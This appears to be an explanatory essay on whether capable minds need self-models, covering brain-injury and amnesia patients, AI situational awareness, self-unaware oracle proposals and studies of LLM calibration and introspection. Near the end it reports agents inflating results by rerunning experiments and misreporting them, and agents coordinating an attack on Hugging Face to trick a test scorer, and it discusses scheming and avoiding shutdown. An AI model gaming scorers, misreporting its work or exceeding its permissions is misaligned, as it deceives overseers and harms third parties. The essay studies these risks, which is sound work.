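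| Recognising his reflection | Wiped a black mark off his nose |
| Finding himself in photographs | Made no mistakes with 32 photographs on either of two days |
| Recognising his face with hair and background removed | Identified 8 of 16 pictures |
| Rating his personality twice, a year apart | Was about as consistent as healthy people |

For the mirror test, an experimenter pretended to brush something off R's nose and secretly marked it with eye shadow. Fifteen minutes later R saw his reflection, wiped off the mark and said, "I wonder how that got there?" By then he would have forgotten that anyone had touched his face.

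R's self-knowledge had two large gaps. He described himself as an introvert. His family remembered him that way before the illness, but his mother and sister now considered him outgoing. He also had no sense of smell and didn't know it. Blindfolded, he couldn't tell a lemon from a piece of tape. When the experimenters took off the blindfold, he saw the lemon and said he could smell it. They asked why he hadn't been able to before, and he replied, "I guess sight makes things easier."

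Philippi and colleagues describe R's intelligence as normal but give no IQ. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* adds that his attention, working memory and metacognition were in the normal range. R also kept most of his self-awareness, so his case can't show whether intelligence depends on it. It is evidence against theories that locate self-awareness in the brain regions he lost.

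Philippi and colleagues think self-awareness probably depends on a network that includes the brainstem, the thalamus and regions towards the back of the brain, which R's illness largely spared. If they are right, it may be hard to find brain-damaged adults who have lost self-awareness but kept their intelligence. Damage to parts of the brainstem can impair consciousness, and researchers can't test the intelligence of someone who is unconscious.

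### Unaware of one's own deficits

R's ignorance of his lost sense of smell is an example of *anosognosia*, a term the neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced for patients who denied that one side of their body was paralysed. Milder unawareness is common. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* (Sigala, Cobandag et al., 2026) states that between 30% and 50% of people with a moderate or severe traumatic brain injury underestimate their deficits or fail to recognise them. Researchers usually measure unawareness by comparing patients' ratings of their own abilities with those of a relative or clinician, or by interviewing the patients.

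One influential theory, the Cognitive Awareness Model, explains how people normally keep such self-knowledge accurate:

1. A person stores beliefs about what they can do.
2. They receive information about how they are doing at the moment.
3. They compare the two and notice any mismatch.
4. They revise the stored beliefs.

Suppose a man who has always had a good memory forgets three appointments in a week. If he can't compare these lapses with his existing view of his memory, he won't notice the change. If he notices it but can't remember what he noticed, he will be surprised again next week. Either failure leaves him with an outdated view of himself, which some researchers call a "petrified self". Juskenaite and colleagues describe a woman with Alzheimer's disease, K.R., whose ratings of her own personality matched how she had behaved before her illness. She could still describe her daughter's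 personality but not that of a carer she had known for two and a half years.

The comparison in the third step requires executive functions, so the theory predicts that patients with poor executive functions will have poor insight into their deficits. Sigala and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 12 of 15 studies found this link. Patients with poor insight tend to be less independent and do worse at work.

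These correlations have several possible explanations. Poor insight could make people less competent, because someone who doesn't realise that he forgets things has no reason to write them down. Poor executive functions could prevent insight, as the Cognitive Awareness Model implies. Or the same damage could cause both problems. Eight of ten studies found that people with more severe injuries had less insight, and severe injuries impair many other abilities. *Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury* (Terneusen, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) links poor insight to damage in the right frontal lobe, and the frontal lobes are also important for executive functions.

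Other results show that insight and executive functions do not always vary together. Terneusen and colleagues describe a study in which people had to withhold a response when they received a signal. Patients with poor insight were as accurate as patients with good insight and healthy people. Sigala and colleagues report that a training programme improved executive functions in 98 people with brain injuries but did not improve their self-awareness. This result counts against the idea that poor insight is due only to weak executive functions. It also makes it less likely that both problems have a single shared cause, although the programme might have improved only the executive functions that matter least for insight.

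Neither study tested whether poor insight reduces competence. A trial could test this by improving patients' insight, perhaps by showing them videos of their own performance, and then measuring whether they got better at problems they had not practised. Sigala and colleagues recommend video feedback for improving insight, but they cite no trial of this kind. Poor insight very probably harms people in daily life, where they have to decide whether to drive or ask for help. There is much less reason to think it makes them worse at reasoning about a problem already in front of them.

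Patients with poor insight have an inaccurate self-model rather than no self-model. A man who no longer sees well enough to drive, but believes he does, may be in more danger than a man who has no beliefs about his driving and hands over the keys when told to. The harm caused by an inaccurate self-model is therefore weak evidence of how someone would manage with no self-model at all.

### Feeling unreal

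People with depersonalisation disorder feel detached from their own thoughts or bodies, often as if they were watching themselves from outside. In 2000 Orna Guralnik and colleagues compared 15 people who had the disorder with 15 who did not. The two groups had similar IQs, but those with the disorder did worse on some tests of attention, short-term memory and spatial reasoning. They may have done worse because the unpleasant feelings distracted them. They still knew who they were and that the feeling of detachment was an illusion, so their experience of themselves had changed much more than their self-concept.

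Psychedelic drugs can weaken the sense of self more dramatically for a few hours. In 2018 Frederick Barrett and colleagues reported that psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, impaired working memory and learning in 20 volunteers, with larger effects at higher doses. The volunteers did not become delirious. But psilocybin also changes perception and attention, so the experiment can't show that losing the sense of self caused the impairment.

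### Growing up without remembering one's life

K.C., D.B., SG and R all had normal memories while they were growing up, and they may have needed those memories to become intelligent.

People with *developmental amnesia* avoid this problem. They suffered damage to the hippocampus in childhood, most of them from lack of oxygen around birth, and never developed normal episodic memory. Children usually start to form lasting memories of events in their lives between the ages of about three and seven, so the damage came before this ability would have developed.

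*Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) summarises results from 18 patients with the condition, whose working memory, literacy and numeracy were all normal. *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding* (Jonin, Calia and colleagues, 2019) describes another patient, a man called KA. The table compares these patients with those described by Davidson and colleagues, including H.C., a young woman with developmental amnesia.

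| Patient | Age at injury | IQ | Memory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.C. | About 30 | 88, later 99 | 61 |
| D.A. | About 41 | 117 | 74 |
| H.C. | About 1 week | 106 | 49 |
| KA | Birth | 97 | 53 |
| Group of 18 (average) | Mostly soon after birth | 95 | 61 |

KA did better than 63% of people at completing abstract patterns but worse than 99% at retelling a story after a delay. H.C. finished an ordinary high school and a year of college, and was engaged to be married. Jon, the best-known person with the condition, has an IQ of 114, according to *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*.

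These patients may be unusual, because doctors diagnose developmental amnesia when a child's memory is much worse than their other abilities. A child whose intelligence had also suffered would probably get a different diagnosis, so the averages don't show how often intelligence survives this kind of damage. But the patients with normal intelligence are evidence that people can acquire it without being able to remember their own lives.

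Some people with amnesia seem to learn facts without remembering learning them. Pauly-Takacs and Moulin (2025), in *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, taught 12 abbreviations to CJ, a 15-year-old who had become amnesic after brain tumours at 11. He needed far more repetition than his younger sister, but five years later he still knew nine of them, while she knew three. He almost never remembered being taught them. For example, he said he knew that NCP stood for National Car Parks from visiting a car park, and that he had known it for nine years. He may have come across some of the abbreviations again during those five years, but his sister may have too.

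People with developmental amnesia learn facts about themselves in the same way. One patient, Jon, usually takes a lift on his way to the laboratory where researchers study him. One day it was broken and he had to climb 171 steps. When he arrived, he said he had taken the lift. Asked how he knew, he answered, "I always take the lift!" He had forgotten the climb but knew his habits. Another patient, Valentine, was as good as other girls her age at recalling facts about her life, such as her teachers' names.

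This limits what developmental amnesia can show, because someone can have an autobiographical self without re-experiencing any of their past. H.C. knew that she was engaged and presumably expected to get married. She had trouble imagining future events when researchers gave her only a one-word prompt, but not when they gave her more detail. Jon can also recollect a few events, and the 18 patients had lost between 28% and 62% of normal hippocampal volume. *When the brain, but not the person, remembers* reports signs that the brain can reactivate parts of an experience that a person with developmental amnesia can't consciously recall.

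So a child can acquire normal intelligence, as IQ tests measure it, with very little ability to relive her past. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* reports that these children still lose their belongings, get lost in familiar places and depend heavily on their families and teachers. As with K.C. and D.A., this could be because they forget so much about the world rather than because they remember so little about themselves.

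These patients all grew up with a self-concept. H.C. jokes about her bad memory, which takes some knowledge of her own abilities. They learned to walk and talk at the usual ages, so they presumably had normal bodily self-models too. Developmental amnesia is good evidence that people can become intelligent without remembering their lives as other people do, but it doesn't show whether they could do so without the other kinds of self-model.

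## Could a capable AI lack awareness of itself?

The people with developmental amnesia all grew up controlling a body. An AI system may have no body, and it may never act if people only ask it questions and read the answers. So researchers might be able to build an intelligence that lacks some kinds of self-model, even though people who lack them are very hard to find.

Much of the case for self-models in animals depends on the fact that an animal controls one body in one place. It has to tell its own movements from movement around it and work out what it can reach. A program that answers chemistry questions doesn't have to do either. Copies of it running in different countries could give the same answers, so none of them needs to represent where it is. It also isn't logically necessary for the program to represent its own thinking, since AIXI, a theoretical agent, learns without doing so.

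However, AI systems can acquire self-models in a way that no animal can. A large language model learns by predicting text, most of it written by people, who often write about what they know, want and remember. They also write about who makes language models, how training works and which mistakes the models make. A model can learn all this because doing so helps it predict text, even if it never needs the knowledge for control. An animal may have a good model of its body but no concept of itself. Similarly, a language model could store thousands of facts about itself without representing that they are about *itself*.

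### Three kinds of AI self-awareness

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, described this possibility in 2022. He divided AI self-awareness into three abilities:

- *Self-knowledge* is having facts about the system that one is, such as that Model X is a neural network.
- *Self-location* is treating those facts as facts about oneself, so that they change what one does or predicts.
- *Introspection* is getting some information about oneself directly, without inferring it from training data or from one's own behaviour.

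He now prefers to call the whole group *situational awareness*, a common AI safety term for a system's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances of its training or use.

Self-knowledge in this sense doesn't require a self-concept. If François has forgotten his own name, he can know that François is in danger without realizing that he is François. Introspection overlaps with metacognition, but a walker who studies a map because she remembers getting lost last time is using metacognition without introspecting.

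Kokotajlo imagined three systems, each of which largely lacks one of the abilities.

| System | What it does | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OracleBot | Predicts text, much of it about OracleBot | Self-location |
| HelperBot | Books flights and edits documents | Introspection |
| GamerFriend | Plays video games and chats with the other players | Most self-knowledge |

OracleBot can predict what researchers will find when they examine its network, and it predicts this more accurately than it does for other networks because it can draw on its own internal activity. But if it reads that OracleBot should do something, it only gets better at answering questions about OracleBot. GamerFriend barely understands what a computer is, but it becomes more talkative when a player mentions that the company now rewards longer conversations.

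Kokotajlo also suggested how to test a real model for self-location. Suppose a developer announces that, in the text used to train its next model, a marker will replace the addresses of people who asked for privacy. That text includes a forum post by a woman who says she asked. Researchers then have the model complete a sentence in which she gives her name and says where she lives. If the post leads the model to predict the marker, it has applied a fact about "the next model" to its own predictions. If it gives the right answer only when asked what the next model should predict, it has self-knowledge without self-location.

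### An oracle with no "me"

In 2019 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposed building a system that lacks self-location. The oracle in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* would learn by filling gaps in a huge amount of text and video. People would then ask it for the most likely scenario in which someone cures cancer within ten years. If it described scientists combining two therapies, people could try that combination.

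The oracle's world model would contain no special label for the oracle, its parts or its effects. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI project was using that computer. It could predict what the project's AI would do, but it would treat that AI like anything else. Byrnes argued that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective, which is close to Lewis's conclusion about the two gods. He hoped to use this lack of self-awareness as a safety measure, because a system that doesn't represent itself as a physical thing seems unable to plan to protect itself or manipulate people.

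One commenter replied that predicting the world often requires a system to represent itself as something that affects the world. If newspapers report the oracle's answers, it can't predict the news without predicting itself. But Byrnes had already allowed for a third-person model of "the oracle in Mexico", which should be enough for predicting newspapers.

To predict Kokotajlo's privacy marker, a system has to know whose training text it is predicting. Suppose a model gives the marker a probability of 1% if it takes the announcement to be about another system, and 90% if it applies the announcement to itself. Language models are usually trained to minimize a penalty of −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability they gave to the text that came next. If the marker then appears, the penalty is 6.6 bits in the first case and 0.15 bits in the second. So even a system that only predicts text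 can benefit from representing itself. The benefit is probably small, since such sentences are rare, and a model could also learn from examples that a marker often follows certain names.

The commenter's other, more practical objection was that nobody knew how to build a powerful predictor that was sure not to represent itself, or how to tell in advance whether one would. Byrnes hoped to keep information about the world apart from information about the system and to verify that the two never mixed. That might work for variables that a programmer has labelled, but a trained network's contents have no such labels. Byrnes conceded that one of his own examples was unclear. In it, a computer with unlimited processing power searches for the best predictive program, and that program might represent itself even if the search doesn't.

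Another commenter pointed out that evolution has no self-model yet produces things that preserve themselves and gather resources. Byrnes answered that evolution keeps useful changes only after they occur by chance, whereas people and dangerous AIs can foresee what will help. But selection could act on oracles too. If operators shut down oracles whose answers they dislike, the survivors will be those whose answers happen to keep them running, even though none of them planned it. Such selection would usually be slower than foresight, giving people more time to notice it.

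In the most useful reply, a commenter argued that Byrnes had picked out the wrong property. The commenter defined an agent as something that chooses actions by their predicted consequences. A system that chose its words this way would be an agent whether or not its memory contained the sentence "I am running on this computer". Adding that sentence to a system that only describes what it expects wouldn't make it an agent. The commenter also doubted that a non-agent would keep anyone safe for long, because somebody would soon use its world model to build an agent.

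About two weeks later, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes called the exclusion of the self unnecessary. He now thought that an oracle could be safe even with a self-model if its training data were fixed in advance and it only answered questions. He also thought that cutting off information about its own workings would probably make its world model worse, since knowing how one came to believe something is useful. It is useful, but a system could record that a belief came from a tabloid without representing itself as the believer. Byrnes later added that he was no longer excited about this research direction.

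In 2025, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues made a more developed proposal, called "Scientist AI." One part of the system would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would weigh several theories by their probability instead of committing to one. The researchers want it to have no lasting goals and no built-in situational awareness. They suggest using it for research and for judging whether another AI's planned action is too dangerous.

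A Scientist AI would be uncertain about which theory is true, much as the monkey was uncertain about which tube held the food, so it wouldn't need to represent its own ignorance. It might also have an accurate theory of Scientist AIs. The proposal relies more on the AI having no goals than on it having no self-knowledge, so it is less vulnerable to the objections Byrnes faced. But it is a research plan, so it doesn't show that such a system would be as capable as an agent.

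### What an assistant has to know

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects many advanced AI systems to become situationally aware unless developers prevent it. He distinguishes general information about the world, including how AI training works, from self-locating information, such as which system one is and who is using it. General information is hard to keep from a capable system, because it is all over the internet and the system can infer some of what developers remove. He is less certain that systems will acquire self-locating information. Learning to predict text may do little to make a model form a self-concept, and a chatbot that outputs "I am GPT-4" may only have memorised the reply, though he is wary of assuming so.

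He argues that useful jobs require self-locating information. A robot butler has to know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, what time it is to arrange appointments, and what its abilities are to judge which tasks to accept. Most of this also applies to an assistant that has no body and works on someone's computer. It has to represent whose email it is answering, what day it is and what it has already sent. If it can read the internet, it may also come across news about the company that trains it.

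The assistant has to work out which of the information it receives applies to its own situation, as Perry's villagers had to after they bought a radio.

Carlsmith concedes that some valuable work, such as coding, fixing security flaws and parts of AI safety research, may not need situational awareness. This is most plausible for short jobs, such as finding an error in forty lines of code, which a program can do without representing itself. But an agent that spends a day on a large project alongside other agents has to keep track of which files it has changed and which messages are for it. The log entry "agent 7 changed this file" is of little use to agent 7 unless it has some way to connect that name to its own actions.

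That connection is a very limited form of self-location. Agent 7 doesn't need to represent that it is an AI, who trained it, or what its training rewarded. The self-location a job requires may therefore be much narrower than the situational awareness that worries Carlsmith, and a developer could try to provide the first without the second.

### Can language models predict their own success?

Metacognition seemed the kind of self-model most likely to matter for solving unfamiliar problems, because a problem-solver with limited time has to judge whether it is making progress. Several researchers have tested whether language models can judge their own progress.

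As with people, a model's overall level of confidence is distinct from how well its confidence separates successes from failures. For example, a model might predict a 90% chance of success on each task it will solve and a 70% chance on each task it will fail. If it solves half the tasks, its average confidence is 80%, which is 30 percentage points too high, but its predictions separate the two groups perfectly.

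Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most could tell their likely successes from their likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

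The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their own chances of success, so errors in those estimates led to bad decisions. Suppose a job pays $10 for success and costs $10 for failure. If a model has a 40% chance of success but estimates it at 70%, its expected gain from accepting is $4 by its own estimate, but it will actually lose $2 on average.

*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success on computer tasks from the description alone. The table shows how far their predicted success rates exceeded their actual ones, in percentage points. Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B are small models, and GLM-5.2 is much more capable.

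| Model | Easier set of tasks | Harder set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

Self-knowledge may appear to grow with ability partly because more capable models have less room to overestimate their success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 10 points, whereas one that succeeds 20% of the time can overestimate it by 80. The two small models are also about the same size, but their overconfidence differs by 16 or 17 points.

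A model can misjudge whether it succeeded at a task even after finishing it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents judged their own completed work. In the worst case, a Gemini model predicted a 77% success rate when the true rate was 22%. Prompting the agents to look for faults in their work reduced their overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

Training can improve an agent's predictions of its own failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded a small agent for stating confidence that matched how its tasks turned out. Its forecasts became useful for spotting failures early, and its success rate didn't fall. The agent learned which tasks it would fail, but got no better at telling which attempts at the same task would fail. This is self-knowledge in Kokotajlo's sense, but it needn't involve introspection, because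 an outsider who watched the agent long enough could also learn which tasks it finds hard.

These results are some evidence against the idea that broad ability depends on accurate metacognition, since models can do a great deal while badly overestimating themselves. But these models, like patients with poor insight after a brain injury, still have self-models, although inaccurate ones.

### Looking for introspection

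*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains introspection with the example of hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without watching how you behave, and nobody else can tell in that way. Philosophers call this advantage *privileged access*. Researchers can look for privileged access in a language model by comparing how well the model predicts itself with how well another model predicts it.

Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests that the first model used information that its behaviour didn't reveal. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the model might work out the answer it would give and then describe that answer. Likewise, a woman can predict whether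 she would order tea or coffee by imagining the waiter's question and noticing her reply, without monitoring how she decides.

Other results give less reason to think that models can introspect. Siyuan Song and colleagues compared models' stated judgments about grammar with the probabilities those models assigned to the sentences. After accounting for how similar the models were, they found that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes this similarity as the main explanation for any apparent advantage of a model's own judgments.

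Song and colleagues also examined models' reports of their own *temperature*, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, a model tended to report a high temperature whatever the setting was. A different model that read the same text could estimate the temperature just as well. The first model was apparently inferring its temperature from what it had written, as Carruthers thinks people often infer their own thoughts from their behaviour.

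Models can also produce misleading explanations of what they do. In a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, the example questions in a prompt always had the right answer listed first. This made the models more likely to choose the first option on a new question, but the pattern didn't appear in their written reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly left out position when they explained why they chose the stockings on the right.

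*Can LLMs Introspect?* describes an experiment that avoids some of these problems. Researchers trained models to choose between options using randomly assigned weights, so that price might count three times as much as size. The models then reported their weights in separate conversations, where they couldn't see their earlier choices. They couldn't have inferred the weights from common sense either, because versions without this training gave reports that had almost no correlation with them (0.10 and −0.01). But training might have stored a fact about the model's preferences along with the preferences themselves. Psychologists face the same difficulty in explaining how D.B., the man with amnesia, could still describe his personality.

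Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested introspection by changing a model's internal activity (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). He recorded the activity that a concept produces, such as text in capital letters, and subtracted the activity for ordinary text. He then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, released in 2025, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when he used the injection strength and part of the network that worked best.

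A model injected with the concept of loudness may start writing about loudness and then infer the concept from its own words. Lindsey's successful cases exclude this, because the model reported an injection before it had written anything about the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) has a similar marking rule, under which a model that denies detecting anything and then names the right concept doesn't pass.

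In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a word such as "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intended. It seems to have checked the word against its own earlier activity. A hoverfly does something somewhat similar when it compares what its eyes register with what its own movement should produce.

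In Lindsey's introspection tests, the two newest Claude models did best overall, which might mean that introspection improves with general ability. However, some older models were reluctant to take part, and versions trained to avoid refusing did better. Even the weakest models could strengthen their internal pattern for a word such as "aquariums" when he told them to think about it while writing something else. Lindsey stresses that failures are still the norm and that he didn't directly show that a model represents its own state.

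The wording of the prompt can matter far more than the choice of model. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a fairly small model, Qwen-32B, which nearly always denied noticing them. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Signs of the injection were present inside the network even when the model denied noticing it, but they weakened in the last layers.

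The model still had difficulty naming the concept. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect identification would provide about 3.2 bits of information, but the model's answers provided 0.61 bits with the ordinary prompt and 1.05 bits with the document. Even so, a researcher who had used only the ordinary prompt would have wrongly concluded that this model couldn't detect injections. Blue marks produced a similar false negative in cleaner wrasse.

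*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have privileged access to their internal states in some tasks, under favourable conditions, but not reliably. It adds that models can pass some standard tests without any such access. Both passes and failures are therefore hard to interpret.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues that situational awareness will nevertheless grow with ability. Models already contain facts about themselves, such as who developed them, and a model that reasons better in general will draw better conclusions from those facts. This supports the view that a self-model is a by-product of intelligence. The argument is plausible for self-knowledge, but it doesn't show that introspection will improve too, because better reasoning about known facts doesn't provide access to new ones. Barkan and colleagues' results for reasoning models also give reason to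 doubt that every kind of self-awareness improves together.

### Overstated results and a search for the scorer

Recent AI agents have behaved in ways that might seem to show either very poor or very good self-knowledge. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gains, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's achieved no real improvement. Both models' write-ups suggested that they had succeeded.

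The models' working notes suggest that this had a different cause from the similar-looking overconfidence in the other experiments. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both had recognised that this would inflate their results. In its notes, Claude Fable 5 described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whichever it was, a misleading report isn't good evidence that a model lacks an accurate representation of what it did.

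The second case is a security incident in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them joined the attack. The reason these agents gave most often was that they wanted to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

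If the agents' written reasoning reflects why they acted, they used information about how the test scored agents to decide what they themselves should do, which is strong evidence of self-location. Some of that information was wrong. They had concluded from a research paper about the test that the scorer would reject results obviously obtained by cheating, so they went to great lengths to avoid a check that didn't exist. Like the fruit flies that misjudged their size, they acted on a representation of their own situation that could be false. None of this requires introspection or an autobiographical self.

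### What would a clean dissociation look like?

No current model clearly combines broad ability with a lack of self-awareness. Leading models are trained on a lot of text about AI, and developers train them to describe themselves as AI assistants. Many also learn by trial and error on long tasks, where keeping track of what they have done helps them succeed. Tests of self-awareness are hard to interpret, because a model may fail due to a poor prompt or a report that doesn't match what it represents internally, and it may pass by repeating something from its training.

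A better experiment would train models that differ only in how much they could learn about themselves. Researchers could build pairs of language models, from small to very large. They would remove all text about AI or written by AI from one model's training data, and an equal amount of text about another technical subject, such as aviation, from the other's. The second removal is a control, because losing any large body of text might reduce a model's ability. Researchers would not train either model to describe itself.

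The researchers would then give both models a wide range of new problems and test for each kind of self-awareness separately. They could test for self-location by adapting Kokotajlo's privacy test. Its announcement would refer to "the system that reads this archive", so the model wouldn't need to know about AI. To test for introspection, they could inject concepts into the network and measure the effects there, without relying on the model's answers. The tests would have to detect self-awareness in the comparison model, because otherwise failing to detect it in the filtered model would be weak evidence that it was absent.

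A simpler filter would keep only text from before 2000, when little had been written about language models. But this would remove a quarter of a century of science, and the remaining text would still be full of people describing themselves. Some people have suggested also training such a model to describe itself as human. That would give it a false self-model, so it wouldn't test whether a capable AI can lack one.

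If the filtered model solved as wide a range of problems as its partner and showed no self-location or introspection, this would dissociate general problem-solving from a self-model, at least for problems that can be solved by answering questions. If it fell behind only on long projects, that would suggest that managing one's own work requires a self-model but answering questions doesn't. The hardest result to interpret would be a filtered model that developed a self-model anyway, because the self-model might be necessary for its abilities or only a by-product. To find out, researchers would have to disable the self-model in the trained network and see which abilities disappeared.

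### Which risks would a lack of self-knowledge remove?

A system without self-location would be much less likely to deceive its developers strategically. Carlsmith worries about "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. This requires the AI to represent that it is being trained. The July attack also depended on the agents applying facts about the scorer to themselves. Lacking self-location wouldn't rule out scheming, since Carlsmith notes that a system might decide to perform well for now regardless of who it was or when it was running. But a system that doesn't represent itself as something people can shut down would have little reason, for example, to plan to avoid being shut down.

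Other dangers would remain. People could ask Byrnes's oracle how to make a weapon. Byrnes imagined an oracle that describes a treatment but omits, as an irrelevant detail, that the treatment would start a plague. The oracle's owner could also connect it to a program that acts on its predictions, and the combined system might be a dangerous agent even if the oracle still had no model of itself.

People who rely on an AI system need to know when it is likely to be wrong, and a system without self-knowledge couldn't warn them because it couldn't predict its own failures. Developers could partly make up for this by recording its mistakes and training a separate program to predict them. Users could then know when to distrust the system, but only on problems similar to those where someone had already seen it fail.
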